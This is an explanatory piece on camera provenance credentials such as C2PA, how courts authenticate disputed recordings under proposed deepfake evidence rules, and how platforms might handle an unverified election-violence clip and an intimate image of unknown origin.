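Suppose an investigator initially thinks a video is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and fakes never have valid camera credentials. The table shows how much a missing credential should change that view:

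| Genuine videos that arrive with credentials | Chance that a video without them is genuine |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

When only 2% of genuine videos have credentials, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a video is fake. When 90% have them, it is strong evidence, but a policy of distrusting videos without credentials is then harshest on people whose genuine videos still lack them. Many of these people would have older phones or rely on an app that strips metadata. Viewers would give their genuine videos only a 9% chance of being real.

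*TRIED*, the WITNESS report by anlen and Wojciak, raises the same concern about access. It concludes that digital divides and implementation problems make it impossible to apply provenance standards universally. It also describes a "detection equity gap", in which detection tools are least useful in the places that most need them. Someone in such a place could film a real attack, have no credential for the footage and get an unreliable result from a detection tool.

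The World Privacy Forum finds that systems that use C2PA to assess trust can treat a file as less trustworthy when its C2PA metadata is missing. For now, a platform should treat missing credentials as no evidence either way, unless it knows that the source normally signs its files.

### Certifying authentic material at capture

A camera that signs each picture gives honest photographers evidence of where their pictures came from, without waiting for anyone to detect a fake. According to the World Privacy Forum, people have already used C2PA to help authenticate photographs of election-related events and conflict zones. However, the signing system has to be in place before the event, because nobody can add a trustworthy capture record to an old video. A faulty camera can also sign a fake, as Nikon's did.

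Credentials can put the person filming at risk. Somebody who films police beating a protester may want viewers to know the video is real without revealing their name, phone or exact position. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA metadata can include precise locations and details about the creator. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that governments might misuse the system and that its tools "may result in human rights violations".

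Supporters of credentials reply that C2PA is meant to be opt-in, that naming the photographer is optional, and that photographers can redact a location. But these protections depend on how companies build their products. The World Privacy Forum warns that an implementation could override the standard's privacy guidance, and according to C2PA's own assessment, redacted information may sometimes remain accessible.

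Leaving out the owner's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous. If a phone signed all its pictures and videos with the same certificate, police who seized it could link them all to its owner. Private signing avoids this by showing that an approved device took the picture without revealing which one. Google's Pixel 10, for example, uses a new key and certificate for each picture. Cryptographers have also designed ways to prove that a published picture is a cropped or blurred version of a signed original without revealing the original. A witness could then hide bystanders' faces and keep the evidence that a camera took the picture.

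Private signing can make a compromised device harder to find and block if its signatures can't be linked. That drawback seems worth accepting for people who film abuses, since exposure could put them in prison or worse.

Some people have devices that can't sign videos, and improving privacy doesn't help them. A free app could sign videos on some older phones, but without secure hardware its credentials would deserve less trust. A human rights group could instead receive a video privately, check it and publish it under its own signature, but viewers would have to trust the group.

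Certification at capture is therefore worth supporting as an option. It becomes much more dangerous when people treat unsigned files as suspect, because witnesses then have little choice but to certify their files if they want to be believed.

### How courts authenticate disputed recordings

Courts often decide whether to admit a recording without knowing who first put it online. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a video must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side claims it is. The jury then decides how much of it to believe.

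Suppose prosecutors offer a video of an assault. The person who filmed it, or anyone else who was there, can testify that it accurately shows what happened. A custody record lists everyone who has held the file since police obtained it, and a hash computed that day can show that nobody has changed it since. Neither shows what happened to the file before then. Lawyers can also compare the video with other evidence, such as the victim's injuries, the weather and footage from other cameras.

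In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra (2024) describes Rule 901's standards as "mild" and warns that a court might admit a deepfake that a jury then believes. Delfino (2025) argues that testimony and metadata checks may not be enough to expose AI fabrication. For example, a witness might sincerely mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* identifies the cost of more thorough checks as a further difficulty.

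The opposite danger is that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Courts seem better protected against this than social media. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* summarises a survey of federal judges released in March 2026. It concludes that in most federal courtrooms, lawyers who call something a deepfake without supporting evidence will not succeed.

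A draft rule, 901(c), would formalise that approach. The side challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered it. If it did so, the side offering the recording would have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. That standard is higher than the present one, but a bare accusation wouldn't trigger it. The National Law Review reports that the advisory committee on evidence rules kept the draft in reserve in 2025 because courts already had ways to assess authenticity and had seen few deepfakes.

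A separate proposal, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards that experts must already meet. It would probably cover a detection classifier's score, whereas Rule 901(c) would cover the disputed video itself.

| Proposal | What it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(c) | Recordings that one side says AI fabricated or altered | Drafted but not adopted |
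| Rule 707 | Machine-generated evidence without an expert | Sent back for revision in June 2026 |

Rule 707 advanced further than Rule 901(c). According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), it received more than 70 written comments and was the subject of testimony at two hearings. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee overseeing the process then declined to recommend the rule and sent it back for further study alongside the deepfake issue. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed.

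### A clip of violence at a polling station

At two o'clock on election day, an anonymous account posts a 20-second video that seems to show men beating voters outside a named polling station. It has no manifest, and the available detectors find no watermark. Two classifiers give conflicting results, and a reverse image search finds no earlier copy.

If a platform can't tell whether a video of an attack during voting is real, it can't safely remove the video as harmful, because the harm depends on whether the attack happened. A fake could frighten people into staying at home, but a genuine video could warn them and help police. The platform can still act on parts of the post that are harmful whether or not the video is real, such as a call to attack election staff or a false claim that voting has ended.

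This is a strong case for slowing distribution. The platform could stop recommending the clip for two hours and send it to the election authority immediately. The authority should check whether the event happened before trying to trace the file. It can phone the polling station, ask police, and look for footage filmed from another position.

The content could carry a notice that its source is unknown and that officials are checking the report. If staff confirmed that the polling station was calm and open, the notice should include that, because "origin unknown" alone would not help voters decide whether to go.

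The clip's missing credentials should not count against it, since a frightened voter with an old phone would probably produce the same kind of file. A signed video from an election observer at the same place would be valuable, even though it couldn't certify the anonymous clip. Before the next election, authorities could give observers cameras that sign their videos but leave out the observer's identity by default.

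If the attack is real, the platform should lift the limits at once. If officials show that it didn't happen, the platform should label the claim false instead of just calling the clip AI-generated, because the clip might be genuine footage from another place. If it's still unclear after two hours whether the attack happened, the platform should lift the limits but keep the notice. Prosecutors could later use the clip in court if a witness or other footage supported it, even if nobody found the original account.

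### An intimate image with no known source

A woman finds a nude image of herself on a social platform. It may be a leaked photograph or an AI fabrication, and hundreds of anonymous accounts have posted it. She asks the platform to remove it.

Here the platform should act on the harm. It needs to check that the request is valid, but it doesn't need to know who made the image or whether it is real. It could hide the image as soon as the request arrives, complete the review within the 48 hours and use a fingerprint to find other copies. Limiting the image's spread would make sense only temporarily, during the review, because the image can cause serious harm even if few people see it.

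An "origin unknown" notice would leave the image online and might encourage people to speculate about whether it was real. Missing credentials are irrelevant, because a real photograph would be no more acceptable than a fake. Certification at capture could make things worse, because a valid camera manifest on a leaked photograph would help prove to strangers that it was genuine and might also reveal the location of the woman in it.

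The platform still has to consider whether the request is honest. Someone might falsely claim to be the woman in the picture, or a performer's former partner might try to remove work that the performer published willingly. Neither dispute requires the platform to trace the file. The person who posted the image should be able to appeal, and the image should stay hidden until a reviewer decides.

The platform should also preserve its upload records and a secure copy of the image. Deleting everything would end the public harm on that platform, but it could prevent police from identifying the person who started it.
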